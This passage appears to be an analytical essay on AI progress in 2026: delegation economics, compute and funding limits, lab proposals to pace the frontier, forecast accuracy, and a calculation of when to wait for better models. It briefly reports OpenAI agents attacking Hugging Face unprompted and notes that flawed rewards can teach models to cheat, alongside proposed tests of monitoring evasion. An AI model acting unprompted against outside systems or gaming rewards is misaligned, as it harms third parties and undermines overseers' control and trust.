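| 99% | 90% | 50% |

From 70% to 90%, the model improves a great deal, but doing the job alone still makes more sense. Somewhere above 91% it starts to save time, and at 99% it halves the work. A user who tried three versions between 70% and 90% would report no change, even though benchmark scores on the single steps kept rising. By the same arithmetic, skilled developers could lose time with a capable model, as they did in METR's first trial, if instructing, waiting and checking took longer than the successful answers saved.

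Gains on real jobs are less abrupt than this, because agents often notice and repair their mistakes, and a person can fix one bad step without redoing the other nine. Different jobs also become worth delegating at different times, so a company's overall benefit may grow quite smoothly even when each employee sees a sudden jump. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern, with agents already dependable enough to watch a training run but failing three times out of four at writing the code that serves models.

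For the freelance jobs too, if a failed attempt is worthless, delegating saves time only when the success rate is higher than the share of the job's time spent on instructing and checking. If that share is 40%, as in the example, delegating to Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, would have wasted the client's time, and delegating to Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3%, would save almost none. A client who can brief the model and judge a finished logo in a tenth of the time it takes to draw one would have saved time with either version.

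## Will the pace last, and does it pay to wait for the next version?

A client who gave a design job to Fable 5.1 in October 2026 might have done better to wait a few weeks for Fable 5.2, which completed more than twice as many of the freelance projects. But the client couldn't have known that in October. Waiting makes sense only if the next version is much better and comes soon. Claim (a), that later models are at least as good, isn't enough. Whether the next version meets those conditions depends on whether developers can keep up the pace and want to.

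### Computing power, money, energy and data

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The record capacity of a single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count. This helps developers train bigger models.

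Slower growth in computing power matters because each step up in capability takes several times more of it than the one before, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains. Steady doublings therefore produce steady gains, and if the doublings come half as often, computing power contributes half as much progress per year. The same rule limits the harm from cuts, since a developer whose capacity grows 2.5-fold a year could give up half of it and be back where it started in nine months.

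Money may become a tighter limit than chips. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on course to spend more on buildings and equipment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. To cover the shortfall, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Investors were still willing to put money into AI in November, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by going public, but a fall in the market could change that within weeks. AI computing also draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state. Unless chips become more efficient, the next doubling of capacity will need that much additional power.

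Text is running short too. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2024) estimated that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit, at least in fields where software can check the answers.

None of these limits has stopped progress so far, partly because recent gains haven't depended on enormous training runs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released three years earlier, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so most of these models used at most roughly five times as much.

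### How long can better training methods make up the difference?

OpenAI has published an unusually direct record of its progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives each model's loss on text that was kept out of its training data, in this case OpenAI's own code. The loss is the average of

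−ln p,

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 had about 0.91, or 40%. A recent model that solved a series of open maths problems had about 0.76, or 47%.

Most of that improvement is recent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 on. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but concedes that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text.

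If the curve is right, pre-training contributed little to the nearly 29-point rise in OpenAI's best ECI score over almost three years, and the rest came from reasoning and other post-training. This is a good reason to be careful with forecasts that AI will stall because one source of progress is running out, though another may not always be available to replace it.

OpenAI attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to investments in research and computing that it made long before, and less to automation. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027, because his company's models went from no notable results in mathematics to many within a short time. The comparison offers some support, but new training methods, unlike mathematical proofs, must be tested in experiments on scarce chips. Some text is also impossible to predict, so a model's prediction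 error (its loss) can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go.

### What would deliberate brakes do?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on limits, and that governments seek a global agreement. He did not propose halting training, and wrote that progress "will still seem fast".

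Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), is more concrete. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable but asks for a legal speed limit on AI that builds its successors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next top model in November but will now wait until January or later, while smaller research projects continue. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company may not use it to develop others. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) adds that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

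OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied within hours in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety methods improve. They favour perplexity, alongside other tests, as the measure. To pass the first limit, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor its models. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's original version of the plan left open what the milestone would be and who would verify it.

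On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's own loss curve and explained why loss is a poor basis for a limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool, but one that leaves out reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
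|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable. It would also have given developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan would rather combine capability tests like the ECI with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors, and a wait before a new model helps build the next. His objection to a limit based on loss alone is convincing, but OpenAI had proposed using other measurements too, so the two companies mainly disagree about which measurement should count most.

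None of these proposals would make claim (a) false, because none takes an existing model away from its users. They would affect how much better the later models are, and when people can use them:

- **Anthropic's training delay** moves one company's next big step back by at least six weeks. At 14 ECI points a year, that is worth 1.6 points, and at the pace of the best public models since June it is worth about 3. Customers would notice only months later, since a model released this winter has already been through pre-training.
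- **A pause in releases** keeps the best public model where it is while the internal ones improve. Claim (a) still holds, but only just, and the gap described in claim (c) widens.
- **A 60- to 90-day wait** would let researchers keep using the previous model in the meantime. It would reduce AI's contribution to progress, not end it.
- **A limit on capability** would let models improve up to the limit and then hold them there until developers met the safety condition. If the limit covered only loss, post-training could still add a lot, as it did between GPT-4o and o3.

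If one company slows down while its rivals keep going, (a) hardly changes. But the rivals may slow down too. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models. So if American companies held back their releases, the open-weight models that many people would use instead might also improve more slowly.

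Efforts to slow AI development have had little visible effect so far. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Yet it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the top ECI score rose by about eight points that autumn. It is also unclear how well outsiders could enforce a slowdown. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that the labs, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further. Their bill would ban superintelligent AI, which would permanently limit progress but leave today's models in place.

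### How good have forecasts been?

Anyone who waits for a better model is relying on a forecast. Researchers made several in early 2025 that were specific enough to check.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on past data, then used one to predict scores for the start of 2026, with separate forecasts for agents with a basic harness and those with a highly optimised one. Two months later, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted a score for mid-2025 in their scenario *AI 2027*. We can also derive a prediction from METR's original seven-month doubling by extending it from the one-hour horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to the release of Opus 4.5 nine months later.

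| Forecast made | Measure and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026, optimised harness | 87% | 80.9% (Opus 4.5) |
| February 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, start of 2026, basic harness | 54% | about 74% (Opus 4.5) |
| March 2025 | METR's 50% horizon, November 2025 | 2 hours 25 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes (Opus 4.5) |
| April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.9% (GPT-5, August) |

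Public models passed 85% later than *AI 2027* predicted, but by eleven months at most, since Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in May 2026. Pimpale and colleagues were too optimistic about the best agents and much too pessimistic about simple ones. They expected a 33-point gap between the two harnesses, but it was about 7 points. They warned that their method ignored the new practice of letting models think for longer, which may explain why the basic harness did so much better than expected.

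The METR extrapolation was too slow by almost a factor of two. A four-month doubling would have given 4 hours 44 minutes, which is almost exactly right. Both forecasts use the same kind of curve and the same starting point, so they differ only in growth rate. In early 2025 the recent data already suggested a faster rate, but they covered only a few models, so a forecaster could reasonably have trusted the longer trend.

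These cases show that experts can misjudge even the next nine to twelve months by a wide margin, though they are too few to show that forecasters tend to err in the same direction. Someone deciding whether to postpone a project usually has less information than those experts had.

### The wait calculation

In 2006 Andrew Kennedy worked out when a crew should leave for another star if spaceships keep getting faster. If the crew leaves too early, a later ship will overtake it, but waiting too long also delays its arrival. Kennedy called his method of finding the departure date that gives the earliest arrival the "wait calculation". Mollick has applied it to AI to ask whether a person should start a long project now or wait for a model that could do it faster. Epoch AI used similar reasoning in *The Longest Training Run* (2022) to conclude that developers should not train a model for more than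 about 14 or 15 months, because a run started later with better chips and methods would overtake it.

Suppose a job takes C months at today's speed, and speed grows exponentially at a rate g per month. If someone waits w months and then uses the same model until the end, the job is done after

w + C·e^(−gw) months.

The first term is the wait, and the second is the time the faster model needs. One more day of waiting pays as long as it shortens the job by more than a day. The best moment to start comes when the two are equal, which is when gC·e^(−gw) = 1. Solving for w gives

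w = ln(gC)/g.

Waiting saves time only if gC is greater than 1, so jobs shorter than 1/g should start at once. If speed doubles every four months, g is ln 2/4, or 0.173, and the threshold is 5.8 months. A 12-month job should start after 4.2 months. The job then takes only 5.8 months, so it ends at 10.0 months instead of 12.

The calculation changes completely if the user can switch to the newest model during the job at no cost. Starting now, the amount of work done by month T is then (e^(gT) − 1)/g, and it reaches C at

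T = ln(1 + gC)/g.

For the 12-month job, that is 6.5 months. The table compares the two cases for different starting dates:

| Start after | Finish with one model | Finish with the newest model throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| 2 months | 10.5 | 7.2 |
| 4.2 months | 10.0 | 8.2 |
| 6 months | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 8 months | 11.0 | 10.4 |

In the right-hand column, waiting never finishes the work sooner, for any job and any growth rate, because work done early leaves less to do later. Switching models once gives most of the benefit. If the user starts now and switches after four months, eight months of work remain, which a model twice as fast does in four, so the job ends at month eight.

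Even if all the early work is useless, the new model can do the whole job in six months and finish at month ten, the same month as with the best possible wait. So starting early takes extra money and effort but doesn't delay the finish, provided that the user is free to start again. Kennedy's crew can't start again, because it can't change engines halfway to a star. A clinical trial of one particular version is in a similar position, and so is a company that has to repeat an expensive approval for every model it uses.

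### A longer horizon is not a faster model

The four-month figure in this example is close to METR's doubling time, but METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, not how quickly it completes them. A model whose horizon doubles may do an old task no faster, or more slowly if it thinks for longer. Putting METR's doubling time into the formula therefore makes waiting look much better than it is.

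METR's trials with programmers give a rough idea of the growth in speed. Developers took 19% longer with AI in early 2025, and those who returned for the next trial took an estimated 18% less time. Their speed with AI, relative to working without it, had therefore risen by a factor of about 1.45 between the trials. If that took only six months, speed was doubling every 11 months and the threshold for waiting was about 16 months. A year-long job should then start at once, even with no chance of switching to a newer version partway through. METR thinks the later estimate is unreliable and probably understates the speedup, so the true threshold could be shorter, but growth would have to be much faster to bring it down to 5.8 months.

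Most projects also include work that a better model doesn't speed up, such as meetings, approvals and deliveries. If such work takes four of the 12 months, a better model shortens only the other eight. Even with the four-month doubling, the best wait is then 1.9 months and saves only about ten days. If some of the meetings and approvals can come first, the user can save more time by doing them while the models improve than by just waiting.

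The formula also assumes that the growth rate is known, but the record of forecasts gives little reason to think it is. Someone who waits 4.2 months expecting speed to double every four months gains two months if the forecast is right. If speed doubles every eight months instead, the job ends at 12.5 months, slightly later than if it had started at once. If progress stops, it ends at 16.2 months. Improvements also come in jumps, with each release, so a user who waits until a set date may just miss a new version, and the next one may be held back for safety reasons.

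For tasks that no model can yet do, the horizon is the right measure, but it gives little reason to wait. METR put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings above 16. At 131 days per doubling, models would reach tasks of that length in about 15 months, and would still fail half the time. A person who started right away would finish 14 months earlier. For a job that takes a person a year, the wait would be about 30 months. Both waits would be shorter if the true horizon was well above 16 hours, which it may have been, but waiting for AI to do a whole job of this kind mainly saves labour rather than time.

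Waiting to save money can make more sense. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, eleven weeks after the older model came out. If the same ratio held for document processing, a company that would have paid $90,000 for it in September could have saved at least $60,000 by waiting until November. The wait would have been worthwhile if each week of delay cost the company less than about $5,500. The company could also have processed its most urgent documents in September and left the rest for the cheaper model.
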